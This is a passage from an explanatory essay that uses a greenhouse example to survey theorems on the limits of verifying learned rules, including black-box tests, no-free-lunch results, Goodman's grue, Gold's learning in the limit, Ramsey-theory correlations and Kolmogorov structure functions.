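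Two hypothetical greenhouses show why this limit exists. In the first, the honest procedure always finds a perfect rule. The second is identical, except that about one tray in 1,440 carries a strange code. A faulty procedure copies the honest one unless its training sample contains the code, and then it returns a rule that is always wrong. Half of all samples of 1,000 trays from the second greenhouse contain the code, so the faulty procedure's average error there is about 50%, and a valid test may approve it at most 5% of the time. But half of all samples of 1,001 trays from the second greenhouse don't contain the code. These look like samples from the first greenhouse, and both procedures return the same rules on them. So a test that approved the honest procedure more than 10% of the time in the first greenhouse would approve the faulty one more than 5% of the time in the second. Inventing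 trays with unusual codes doesn't help, because there are infinitely many codes to try.

With 4,000 trays, the chance that the code is missing falls to one in sixteen, and the limit on the chance of approval rises to 80%. Harder questions need far more data. The table gives the least data that could allow an 80% chance of approval when α is 5% and the worst rule is always wrong.

| Procedure's true error | Threshold to beat | Data needed, in multiples of the training size |
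|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | about 4 |
| 0% | 10% | about 26 |
| 5% | 10% | about 51 |

Luo and Barber also show that a simple test comes close to the limit in some settings, so cross-validation, resampling and synthetic data can't improve on it much there. The test splits the data into batches of n + 1 cases, trains on n cases in each batch, tests on the one left over, and counts the mistakes. A grower could make the test more powerful by asking how the procedure does when trained on fewer trays, but the procedure would probably do worse. For losses with no upper bound, no black-box test does better than approving at random.

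Learning theorists have shown that procedures tend to generalise better when they are *stable*, meaning that removing one training case barely changes the loss on a new case. But Luo and Barber prove that the same limit applies if we assume only that the average change is below 2/n, which is one in 500 for 1,000 trays, or below any looser bound. The faulty procedure in the second greenhouse shows how this can happen. Removing a tray changes the procedure's output only if that tray is the only one with the code, and the chance of that is about one in 2,900.

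A much stronger assumption is enough. For a procedure without random steps, the error of a fitted model differs on average from the procedure's average error by at most 2n times the average change. If that change is one in 100,000 and n is 1,000, the average difference is at most two percentage points. A held-out test of one model then answers both questions, because the models are about equally good. Luo and Barber note that even fairly simple procedures are often more variable than this in practice. They also cite earlier work showing that stability is hard to establish with black-box tests.

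It is reasonable to believe that most software doesn't sabotage itself when it encounters a strange code, and reading the program may confirm this. For a simple method such as nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training cases, Luo and Barber consider the error fairly easy to estimate even when the source is unknown. Their theorem covers the case where nothing is assumed about the procedure or the source. They leave open whether some milder assumption than extreme stability would be enough.

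The same kind of limit applies to the common research claim that one procedure is better than another. If a model trained with a new method beats a rival model on held-out data, the test supports a claim about those two models. To support the claim that the method is better, researchers need many training runs on separate data, or an argument from how the method works.

### Detecting a signal without finding it

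The grower can sometimes show that a good rule exists with too little data to find it. In *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, Kong and Valiant (2018) estimate how much of the variation in numerical labels, such as days until sprouting, a linear function of the notes could explain. (A linear function multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results.) With d measurements per case, finding a good linear function takes a number of cases proportional to d, but estimating how well the best one would do can take a number proportional to √d.

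To see how, suppose the measurements are uncorrelated, and that both the measurements and the labels are scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two trays, we multiply their labels together, then by the similarity of their notes, which is the sum over all d measurements of one tray's value times the other's. If the labels follow a linear rule, trays with similar notes tend to have similar labels, so this product is positive on average. Its mean equals the share of the variation in the labels that the best linear function explains.

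The product for a single pair is very noisy, with a standard deviation of √d if there is no signal. But n trays form about n²/2 pairs, and averaging over all of them reduces the standard deviation to about √(2d)/n. With 10,000 measurements and 1,000 trays, that is about 0.14. If the notes explain the labels completely, the result would be near 1, about seven standard deviations above pure noise. Yet 1,000 trays are far too few to learn 10,000 weights, because each weight would contain a lot of noise. Much of that noise averages out when the data are combined into a single estimate.

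The result holds for any relation between notes and labels, but it covers only the share that a linear function can explain. It also requires a limit on how much rare, extreme values can dominate, and knowledge of how the measurements vary together (their *covariance*). A grower could learn the covariance from trays with notes but no labels, though she would need at least on the order of d of them. If the covariance is unknown, Kong and Valiant can still estimate the share from fewer than d cases under further assumptions, but the reduction is smaller. Without limits on the covariance and the weights, a number of cases proportional to d may not be enough to tell a perfect linear rule from pure noise, because the rule may depend on combinations of measurements that hardly vary.

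Their results for yes/no labels need stronger assumptions, including normally distributed measurements and a particular formula linking them to the probability of a "yes". A learner with limited computing time needs some restriction. If the labels can depend on the notes in any way, it is NP-hard to tell whether the best linear classifier is right 99% of the time or none is right even 51% of the time, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist.

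Kong and Valiant suggest using their method to decide which data to collect. A medical team with records of 20,000 genes for a few hundred patients can't train a good predictor of disease, but may be able to estimate whether more genetic data would make one possible. For the prediction view, this means that a learner can have good evidence that a predictive rule exists without having found it.

Detection isn't always easier than estimation, though. Juditsky and Nemirovski (2002), in *On Nonparametric Tests of Positivity/Monotonicity/Convexity*, study a noisy curve of limited roughness and ask how far it is from being, say, always increasing. They find that estimating this distance, or even just testing whether the curve is always increasing, is as hard as estimating the whole curve, up to a logarithmic factor.

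### Checking someone else's result

Suppose the grower pays a company with much more data to find a rule for her. She could ask for a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed computation, but such a proof wouldn't show that the model is any good, as Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. The company may have used skewed data, and even a model trained exactly as agreed can perform badly.

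If she only wants to know the error of the company's rule, she can run a held-out test. The number of cases she needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the precision she wants. Learning a rule with error ε takes at least on the order of d/ε cases, where d is now the *VC dimension* of the hypothesis class, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For ε = 5% and d = 1,000,000, testing takes about 400 cases and learning takes at least about 20 million, ignoring constant factors. So when she knows that the class contains a nearly perfect rule, learning can take arbitrarily many times more cases than testing.

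Judging a rule is harder when she doesn't know how good the best rule in the class is. A rule with 15% error might be the best available or much worse than the best. She needs evidence that no other rule in the class does much better, and the company can help her get it even if she doesn't trust the company.

Suppose the class contains only rules of the form "trays closer to the window than x metres sprout". The company reports that 14% of all trays stand within one metre and fail, and that another 14% stand beyond three metres and sprout. If x is one or more, the rule gets the first group wrong. If x is less than one, it gets the second group wrong. Every rule in the class therefore has an error of at least 14%, and a rule with 15% error is nearly the best. The grower can check both percentages on her own random sample of trays, and she will probably find out if the company has lied about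 them.

Goldwasser and colleagues build a richer class from many simple thresholds like these. For that class, checking a single message from the company takes roughly the square root of the number of cases she would need to estimate the best possible error on her own. However, they also construct a class for which verification takes as many cases as learning does, up to a logarithmic factor.

The client can also use data that is easier to get. For rules built from a small number of parities (a *parity* records whether an odd number of chosen inputs are switched on), they give a method in which the company chooses which cases to have labelled, while the client needs only random labelled ones. A company with a greenhouse could sow trays under any conditions it liked, while the grower has to use whatever conditions occur.

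Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) reduce the client's share of the work further in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*. Their client can find the parities that best match the labels using a number of random cases that depends on the accuracy and number of parities she wants, but not on the number of inputs. They prove a similar result for *juntas*, rules that depend on only k of the inputs. The client needs on the order of 2ᵏ cases, so for k = 5 the bound is the same whether her notes list a hundred conditions or a million. These results assume that the company can obtain the label for any combination of inputs it chooses, and that every combination is equally common, which is true of few real sources.

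Both groups want methods in which an honest company can do its part efficiently. Gur and colleagues show that the problem is trivial without this requirement, because a client could check a result for any class and any source with a constant number of labelled cases. *Refereed Learning* (2025) points out that most work on untrusted helpers verifies that a specific learning algorithm ran correctly and doesn't evaluate an opaque model whose training is unknown.

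### What data can show only from one side

A held-out test gives a lower limit on how predictable the labels are. If the window rule's error is at most 12.3%, sprouting can be predicted at least that well. The test gives no upper limit, because a better rule may exist. Suppose no two trays ever have the same notes. Then no sample can show whether the labels come from independent coin flips or from a fixed table that assigns an arbitrary answer to every possible set of notes, though a perfect rule exists only in the second case. Kong and Valiant could estimate the best possible error only because they limited the rules to linear functions.

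In *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, Donoho (1988) found the same asymmetry in a different problem. A *density* is a curve that shows how common each value of a measurement is, and its peaks often indicate separate groups. If the grower plots how long seeds take to sprout, three peaks might mean three varieties in the mix. Donoho shows that, without any assumption about the shape of the curve, data can justify a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the density has at least three peaks", but not a statement that it has at most three.

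However many peaks the grower finds, the true curve might have more. Any density could have an extra narrow peak that contains only one seed in a million. A sample of 1,000 seeds would miss that peak 99.9% of the time, so the data would usually look the same with or without it.

For the first part, Donoho looks at all the distributions close enough to the data to be plausible. With 1,000 seeds, the grower can do this as follows.

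1. For each moment, work out what share of the seeds have sprouted by then.
2. Draw a band of 4.3 percentage points on either side of this curve. With at least 95% confidence, the corresponding curve for the whole source lies inside the band at every moment. (The inequality behind this has the same form as Hoeffding's, so the margin is the same.)
3. Among all the densities whose curves fit inside the band, find the smallest number of peaks.

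If the smallest number of peaks consistent with the band is three, the true density has at least three, unless the band is one of the 5% that miss the true curve. The method works because a small enough change to a distribution can add peaks but can't remove them, so it gives a lower bound on the number of peaks but no upper bound. Compression certificates are one-sided in the same way.

Statisticians have to assume something about the curve to get two-sided statements. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* cites Donoho's point that useful confidence bands around a completely arbitrary curve usually don't exist, and uses restrictions such as a limit on how rough the curve can be.

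Another option is to ask for something weaker than 95% confidence at a given sample size. *Almost sure classification of densities* (Devroye and Lugosi, 2002) requires only that a learner who guesses again after each new observation make finitely many mistakes. By this standard, a learner can decide whether a density has a single peak, which is impossible under Donoho's stricter standard. But the learner never knows whether she has made her last mistake, just as she never knows whether her estimates of K(x) have settled on the right value.

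Some properties fail even this test. A learner can eventually settle whether all the values of a measurement lie between −5 and 5, because a single value outside that range shows that they don't. But Devroye and Lugosi show that no method can settle, for every density, whether all the values lie within some finite range if the range isn't specified in advance.

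## No verification without prior assumptions

Donoho could not set an upper limit on the number of peaks in a density without first assuming something about its shape. Defenders of the prior-assumptions view think every conclusion about unseen cases also depends on prior assumptions, however large the sample. Their main arguments come from learning theory, philosophy, the theory of computation and the study of unavoidable patterns.

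### Counting every labelling equally

Suppose the grower records three yes-or-no facts about each tray: whether it is warm, whether it is wet and whether it is near the window. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of tray, and for simplicity trays of the same kind always get the same label. She has sown seven of the kinds, and the warm ones sprouted while the cool ones failed. She has never sown a tray that is warm, dry and far from the window.

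Two complete labellings fit what she has seen, one in which the missing kind sprouts and one in which it fails. Any prediction is right in only one of them. The same holds for each of the 128 ways of labelling the other seven kinds, so every learner is right about the missing kind in 128 of the 256 possible labellings. A learner that expects warm trays to sprout averages 50% accuracy on the missing kind, and so does one that always predicts the opposite of what the pattern suggests.

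This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short proof of a general version. If all labellings are equally likely, the label of an unseen case is independent of the labels already seen, so with two possible labels, any guess is wrong half the time.

Learners don't even differ in how risky they are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 128 strategies for basing the predictions on earlier days, and eight possible histories of tasty and bad breakfasts. Every strategy makes no mistakes in one of these histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent,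 and that cross-validation is therefore no better justified than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the rule that does worst on the held-out cases.

The theorem covers only the kinds of tray that the learner hasn't seen. If the eight kinds are equally common, a learner that memorises the seven known labels has a population error of at most 12.5%, however the eighth kind behaves. But with a hundred yes-or-no facts there are 2¹⁰⁰ kinds. If those are equally common, the grower will practically never see the same kind twice, so memorising won't help her.

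Held-out tests also remain valid under the theorem. If coin flips had set the label of each of those 2¹⁰⁰ kinds, nearly any rule would get about 500 of 1,000 test trays wrong, and the held-out interval would correctly put its error near 50%. The window rule got only 80 wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rule with a 50% error would do that well with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵³. So the grower can find out that the labels in her greenhouse were not set by coin flips, provided that her test trays are independent draws from the source. The theorem implies only that she had no reason, before the test, to expect her rule to pass.

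### Whether equal weights are neutral

Giving every possibility equal weight is a strong assumption, though it can look neutral. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the sky has been blue for a thousand years. If every possible history of sky colours is equally likely, the sky is still as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a uniform distribution over learning situations amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. It makes unseen labels independent of seen ones, so nobody can use the seen labels to predict the unseen ones.

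This reply weakens Wolpert's conclusion more than it weakens the prior-assumptions view, because any other choice of weights is also an assumption. Suppose the grower starts by thinking that the rule "warm trays sprout" is nine times as likely as the same rule with an exception for warm, dry trays far from the window. Both rules fit her seven observations perfectly, so the observations leave the ratio at nine to one. If she has ruled out every other rule, she can predict with 90% confidence that the missing kind of tray will sprout. Her confidence above 50% comes entirely from the ratio she started with.

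Lattimore and Hutter propose weights that favour simplicity. In Solomonoff's prior, each program has weight 2 to the power of minus its length, so labellings with short descriptions get most of the weight. They prove that a learner can then do better than guessing. Their learner predicts 1 for the few remaining cases if every label so far is 1. It makes no mistakes on the labelling that is 1 everywhere, whose description is so short that its weight stays above a fixed amount however many cases there are. On all other patterns of seen labels, the learner can at least match a coin flip.

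They call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only that the error is somewhere below 50%. They doubt that the best learner would do well, even with Solomonoff's prior, unless its training data were well chosen. They also cite a proof that some unequal weightings of the labellings give no learner an advantage. Unequal weights therefore help only if they favour the right labellings, and no computer can calculate the weights in Solomonoff's prior.

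Other researchers have studied whether real data sets resemble those in the theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from the fact that sequences of coin flips can rarely be compressed. They prove that with randomly chosen labels, no classifier much shorter than the list of labels can fit even the training data much better than guessing. For a million coin-flip labels, the probability is at least 1 − 10⁻⁹ that no classifier with a 10,000-bit description saves more than about 1% of the bits needed to list them.

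Labels in real data sets, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks as compressors. As in Rissanen's principle, they added the bits needed to describe the network to the bits needed to describe the labels given the network. For two standard collections of labelled photographs and most of the tables of data they tried, the total was far smaller than the number of bits in a plain list of the labels.

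They also report that neural networks favour simple patterns, even ones they were not designed for. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas. Language models with random settings did the same before any training. The researchers also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks built for photographs. They proved that these networks would do well on new cases from the same tables, although the images had no spatial structure.

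These results show that equal weights describe such data sets badly. However, people mostly collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern, so published data sets are not a fair sample of possible problems. We also have to generalise from past problems to a new one to conclude that the next problem will be simple. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies such generalisations, and we can't answer by citing their past successes, because that would again be generalising from the past.

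### Rival projections of the same evidence

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. If we conclude that all emeralds are green, we expect those first examined after that date to be green, but if we conclude that all emeralds are grue, we expect them to be blue.

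Suppose we say a tray of seeds "sprails" if it is sown before 2030 and sprouts, or is sown in 2030 or later and fails to sprout. Every warm tray in a grower's greenhouse so far has both sprouted and sprailed. She wants to know why she should expect warm trays sown in 2030 to sprout rather than sprail.

Goodman argued that which word seems more complicated depends on which one you learned first. "Sprail" seems more complicated to us because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "sprail" would define "sprout" as sprailing before 2030 and not sprailing afterwards, and would object that our word mentions a date.

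The invariance theorem limits how much a hypothesis's complexity can differ between their two languages, but the limit doesn't help here. Suppose it takes 50 bits to define one word in terms of the other. If each speaker weights each hypothesis by 2 to the power of minus its length in her own language, she will favour her own projection by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Data from before 2030 won't change that factor, because both projections fit every tray sown by then. The first warm tray of 2030 will refute one of the two, but a rival with a later date can take its place.

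The same-source assumption behind held-out tests excludes "sprail" only because the grower states the assumption in terms of sprouting. For warm trays, if the chance of either sprouting or sprailing stays constant, the other chance jumps in 2030. A held-out test in 2029 supports both projections equally, and the grower chooses between them when she decides which chance to treat as constant.

Goodman thought we should project the words that people have long used in successful predictions, which he called "entrenched". That describes what careful people do, but it doesn't explain why a word's history should bear on what seeds will do. The grower can also say that she knows of no way for a calendar date to affect germination. This is a good reason to ignore "sprail", but her knowledge of germination comes from earlier generalisations, and each of them faced the same problem.

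### Settling on the truth without knowing it

In 1967, E. M. Gold studied a more modest goal than verification, much like the one Devroye and Lugosi later set for densities. A learner *identifies the truth in the limit* if it guesses again after each new item and eventually settles on the right answer, whether or not it knows that it has.

If the truth is on a known list of exact hypotheses, a learner can eventually settle on it by a simple method that Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, calls learning by enumeration. The learner always guesses the first hypothesis on the list that agrees with all the data so far. If the truth is fifth on the list and each of the first four makes a different prediction at some point, the data will eventually rule those four out, and the learner will then stay with the fifth. But it can't tell whether the next data point will rule out the fifth as well. Vitányi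 and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, compare this to being told to turn right at the last intersection when you don't know which intersection is last.

Even this modest goal can be impossible to reach. Suppose the grower wants to know which seed varieties can sprout in her greenhouse, but hears only about successes. The varieties are on an endless numbered list, and either all of them can sprout or only the first k can, for some unknown k. Gold's argument shows that every learner fails in at least one of these cases.

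1. Report successes with variety 1 until the learner guesses "only variety 1". It must do so eventually, since otherwise it would fail if that were the truth.
2. Then report successes with variety 2 as well, until the learner guesses "only varieties 1 and 2".
3. Continue in the same way. The reports eventually include every variety, so the truth is that all of them sprout, but the learner has changed its mind endlessly.

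A learner that guesses "all varieties" from the start avoids the endless changes but fails if the true list is shorter. Gold wrote that if you guess too large a language, "the sample will never tell you you're ...". He was concerned with how children learn to speak. If a child thinks "dog" means any animal, hearing dogs called "dog" will never prove her wrong.

Vitányi and Chater reply that this argument needs a source that deliberately misleads the learner. If the reports are independent draws with fixed probabilities, a variety that could turn up is certain to do so eventually, so a long absence is evidence against it. They prove that a learner can then identify the exact probabilities in the limit, with probability 1. Their method compares each candidate on a list with the observed frequencies and picks the earliest of those that agree best, and this choice eventually stops changing.

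The result holds only if a computer can produce either every candidate on the list or everything that isn't a candidate. No such list contains every computable probability distribution, meaning every distribution that a computer can calculate. An earlier version of the paper claimed too much, and other researchers responded by proving that no method works for all computable distributions.

The learner also can never be certain that its answer is right. Suppose the list contains a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 50.0001%. After a trillion flips, the typical error in the observed frequency is still half the difference between the two probabilities. More flips will distinguish these two coins, but the list may contain others whose probabilities are even closer.

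The grower can still announce a weaker claim, such as her held-out interval for the window rule's error. Gold's framework rules out certainty about the exact rule or probability, so his results count much more against the rule claim than against the fitted-model claim.

For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a computable sequence on which every prediction is wrong. We can produce it by running the program on the bits so far and writing down the opposite of its prediction each time. This requires only the program's code and a few extra instructions, so the argument doesn't rely on random labels or equal weights. No computable learner can therefore predict every computable sequence, even if we allow it finitely many mistakes.

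A learner that assigns starting probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as data arrive (a *Bayesian* learner) can't avoid this. Belot explains that if some computable learner can master a class of sequences, a computable Bayesian learner can too. But the Bayesian learner can't, in general, become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it sees. It may predict correctly from some point on while giving its predictions little more than even odds.

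### Patterns that large data must contain

In 2008, Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, wrote that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, reply with theorems from Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure must be to guarantee that it contains a given pattern. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other.

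Another example concerns evenly spaced symbols. The string 01100110 has no three equal symbols at evenly spaced positions. But every string of nine bits does. To see why, suppose some nine-bit string had none, and let position 5 be 0. (If it is 1, swap all the symbols.)

1. Suppose positions 4 and 6 are both 1. Then positions 2 and 8 must be 0, because otherwise positions 2, 4 and 6 or positions 4, 6 and 8 would match. But now positions 2, 5 and 8 are all 0.
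2. Suppose position 4 is 0. Since position 5 is also 0, positions 3 and 6 must be 1, which forces position 9 to be 0. With 0 at positions 5 and 9, positions 1 and 7 must be 1. With 1 at positions 6 and 7, position 8 must be 0. Then position 2 must be 1 to avoid a match with positions 5 and 8. But now positions 1, 2 and 3 are all 1.
3. If position 6 is 0, the same steps work in mirror image.

Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to patterns of any length. For every k, all sufficiently long binary strings contain k identical, evenly spaced symbols. Calude and Longo conclude that a large enough database must contain regularities of any chosen size, even if the data came from rolling dice, and that more data makes the problem worse.

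The patterns the theorem guarantees are tiny relative to the size of the data. Mathematicians know only a few of the exact lengths for two symbols. The last column of the table gives the longest pattern that fair coin flips of the same length contain at least once on average.

| Length of string | Equal, evenly spaced symbols guaranteed | Longest expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 4 |
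| 35 | 4 | 7 |
| 178 | 5 | 11 |
| 1,132 | 6 | 16 |

Ordinary chance produces much longer patterns than the theorem guarantees. The amount of data needed to guarantee a pattern grows quickly with the pattern's length. A 1968 result by Elwyn Berlekamp implies that some strings of more than nine million bits contain no 20 equal, evenly spaced bits. A statistician who compares a pattern with what coin flips would produce, and accounts for how many patterns she looked for, has already allowed for everything that Ramsey theory makes unavoidable.

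The theorem also doesn't determine which pattern will appear or where. In a group of six people, it guarantees three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers, but neither one in particular. In the greenhouse, it guarantees that some evenly spaced trays have the same label, but it gives no reason to expect the trays near the window to be the ones that sprout.

Calude and Longo also make a stronger claim, that most correlations in large databases are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Coin flips could produce any finite set of labels, including one that perfectly matches a true rule, so a pattern can appear in random data without every instance of it being spurious.

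To show that most correlations are spurious, they point out that almost all long strings are incompressible. But this argument counts every possible database equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does with labellings, and real databases aren't a random selection from all possible ones. They cite an average compressed size of about 86.4% of the original for practical compression, and calculate that a random string of 2,048 bits would shrink that much with a probability below 10⁻⁸². If files typically shrink that much, their own example suggests that real data is far from random.

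They have a separate argument against predicting by analogy with the past. Imagine 100 numbered balls in an urn, with one randomly chosen ball moving between this urn and another every second. All the balls will eventually return to the first urn, but this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average, trillions of times the age of the universe. A learner who waited for an exact repeat of past conditions would almost never make a prediction. This is a good argument against Anderson, but most learners don't wait for exact repeats. They treat similar cases alike, so they have to assume something about which similarities matter.

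Pawliuk (2018), in *Ramsey Theory and Big Data*, presents joint work with M. Waddell that tries to count how much of a pattern is unavoidable. They use a narrower definition, on which a correlation is spurious if combinatorial facts force it to appear. Suppose we join every pair among n people with a red or blue line. In 1959 the mathematician A. W. Goodman (not the philosopher of "grue") proved that the share of triangles with all three sides the same colour is at least

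¼ × (n − 4) ÷ (n − 1).

For six people this is 10%, or two of the twenty triangles. For a hundred people it is about 24%.

Pawliuk asks how to interpret a group of a hundred people in which 30% of the triangles are single-coloured. Most of that share is unavoidable, so reporting the 30% as a discovery would be an exaggeration. The excess is still informative, because if coin flips set the colours, the average share would be 25%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 30% would be more than 40 standard deviations above average. The two researchers tried the method on voting records of the 435 members of the 1984 US House of Representatives, linking members by how many of 16 votes they disagreed on. They suggest that the count could serve as a measure of randomness, though the slides leave open how to interpret such counts for other kinds of pattern.

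### When a preference for simplicity misleads

Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems* that a learner can go badly wrong even under Lattimore and Hutter's main assumption, that simple data are more likely than complicated data. The learner may find a simple model that fits a huge data set and passes all the learner's own checks, while later data require a much more complicated model. They call this a simplicity bubble. The string that alternated for 1,000 bits and then turned into coin flips has the same basic structure.

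Their proof builds a source around the learner, much as the unpredictable sequence was built around a predictor.

1. The source contains a copy of the learner's program. It searches for a very large data set on which the learner returns a simple model and accepts it as optimal.
2. It then adds new data for which that model fails. The best model for all the data together is so complicated that nobody could work it out from the learner, the first data set and the simple model.
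3. The size of the first data set is what makes the deception likely enough to matter. It exceeds every number that programs up to a certain length can print. Any data set at least that large must itself have a long description, because otherwise a short program could print the data and count them. So other data sets of that size are not much simpler than the deceptive one.

If simpler data sets are more probable, the deceptive data set is at least as probable as any other particular data set of that size or larger, up to a constant factor that depends on the learner.

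The result needs strong assumptions. The learner must be computable, and any random choices it makes must come from a pseudorandom generator. The source must follow the universal distribution, which gives each data set a probability of roughly 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity. The data must also be larger than a value of the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number that programs of a given length can print (plus one, in this paper). This function eventually outgrows every computable function, so for a learner of any realistic length the theorem applies only to data sets far larger than anyone could store.

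Abrahão and colleagues write that the effect will always occur for sufficiently large data sets, but the theorem supports only the narrower claim that a preference for simplicity doesn't by itself make deception negligible. A data set can be as probable as any other single data set and still be very improbable, just as any one ticket in a large lottery is unlikely to win. The constant factor can also be enormous, since it may grow exponentially with the length of the learner's program. Abrahão and colleagues leave open whether much smaller data sets can deceive a learner in the same way.

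Independent draws from an unchanging source avoid the problem. The researchers' example is a learner estimating how often a fair coin lands heads. By the law of large numbers, a misleading sample becomes less likely as the data grow. For other sources, they propose a condition they call complexity caging: either the whole data set, including the part still to come, or the best model for it must be at most slightly more complex than the learner. They haven't shown that this condition excludes every deceptive data set. The grower also couldn't check the condition from her sample, because it concerns data she doesn't have yet.

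### Stating the condition

These arguments show that the grower's conclusions about unseen trays depend on conditions, not that she can verify nothing. She can often state those conditions exactly.

If sprouting in the eight kinds of tray depends on at most one of the three facts, only eight rules are possible: "all sprout", "none sprout", and two for each fact, such as "warm trays sprout" and "cool trays sprout". Any two of these rules disagree on at least four kinds of tray, so the seven kinds she has seen leave at most one rule. In her case that rule is "warm trays sprout". If the assumption is true, the missing kind will sprout, whatever weights are chosen.

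Her data can also show that the condition is false. Of the 128 possible ways to label the seven kinds, only eight agree with one of the rules. If coin flips had set the labels, then about 94% of the time she would have discovered that the condition was false. But passing this check doesn't prove that the condition is true, because the missing kind may be an exception.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the same idea to explain how learning theory can recommend some methods over others despite the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert treated a learner as something that takes only data, but many standard methods also take a hypothesis class, which the user chooses. For any class that isn't too rich, and given enough independent cases, a method that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample will do nearly as well as the best rule in that class. A method that picks the rule with the *most* mistakes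 has no such guarantee. This difference is a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite without claiming that the world is easy to learn about.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out that for any hypothesis class there are learning situations in which the class does badly, so a method can be justified relative to a class but never absolutely. The grower therefore has to defend her choice of class with what she knows about seeds and greenhouses. A critic who doubts her conclusion can then dispute a specific claim, such as that moisture makes no difference to warm trays, and she can test it by sowing some warm, dry trays far from the window.

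## Structure relative to the learner's computing power

The shortest description of the grower's 1,000 labels used 20 bits for the window rule and 475 bits to correct its mistakes. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the total, so it doesn't separate the 20 bits we might call structure from the 475 we might call noise. The total is highest for coin flips, which have no structure.

Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise for an observer with unlimited computing time. Defenders of the computing-power view think this idealisation is a mistake, because data that follow a simple rule may still look like pure noise to every observer with a realistic computer.

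### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Kolmogorov suggested describing a string x in two steps: name a finite set S that contains x, then say which member of the set x is. The set acts as the model. Naming it takes K(S) bits, and picking out x takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The *structure function* gives the smallest second part that is possible when the first part may use at most α bits:

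h(α) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

In this example, a list of 20,000 labels records whether each tray sprouted. Each tray had an 80% chance of sprouting, and exactly 16,000 did. The figures below are for a list of known length and exclude the fixed parts of the programs.

| Set that contains the labels | Bits to name the set | Bits to pick out the labels | Total |
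|---|---|---|---|
| All lists of 20,000 labels | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Lists with exactly 16,000 "yes" labels | 15 | 14,431 | 14,446 |
| The same, but with the first 10,000 labels copied out | 7,233 | 7,213 | 14,446 |
| This list alone | 14,446 | 0 | 14,446 |

The first 15 bits describing the set reduce the number of bits needed to pick out the labels by more than 5,500. After that, each extra bit describing the set reduces that number by only one. Kolmogorov took this one-for-one exchange as the mark of data that are random in a positive sense.

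A set is a *sufficient statistic* for the list if its two-part description is as short as the shortest possible description, to within a small allowance. The last three sets in the table all qualify. The *sophistication* of the list is the complexity of its simplest sufficient statistic, so the list has 15 bits of structure and 14,431 bits of noise. Fair coin flips and perfectly alternating labels both have a sophistication near zero, which seems right.

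Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, give a strong justification for choosing models this way. They call a string x typical of a set S if x has no description, given S, that is much shorter than log₂|S| bits. For every x and every limit α on the complexity of S, the set with the shortest total description is also the one of which x is most typical, up to terms logarithmic in the length of x. This is certain, not just highly probable, and it doesn't require the true source to be among the models.

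A good explanation of the data doesn't have to identify their cause. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine flipping a fair coin 100,000 times and getting 0 every time. A method that answered "a fair coin" would be right about the source, but they call it a bad method because these data are not typical of a fair coin. Sophistication therefore measures the structure of the data at hand, and a learner needs an assumption about the source to conclude anything about the next tray.

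No program can compute the structure function for every string. The function reaches zero when α is just large enough to describe x by itself, so computing it would reveal K(x), which is also uncomputable. As with K(x), a step-by-step procedure can approach the function from above, but the learner never knows when the procedure has reached the true value. The number that measures how well the best set fits is even harder to get. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no such procedure can approach it with any useful precision. They think the learner can do without it, because "we want the best model rather than a number that measures its goodness". That is reasonable for someone who only has to choose a model, but someone who wants to verify a pattern needs the number too.

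### Arbitrary choices in the split

In *Two Problems for Sophistication* (2015), Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans argue that many proposed measures of this kind are unsound, and that structure may be impossible to measure objectively.

A universal interpreter, a program that runs any other program, can serve as the model for every string. Its size is fixed, and the string's shortest program becomes the "noise" it takes as input, so every string has the same small amount of structure. Definitions of sophistication must therefore exclude the interpreter, for example by allowing only finite sets or only programs that halt on every input. They must also set a limit on how far the combined length of model and noise may exceed the minimum. Each of these choices can move the line between structure and noise.

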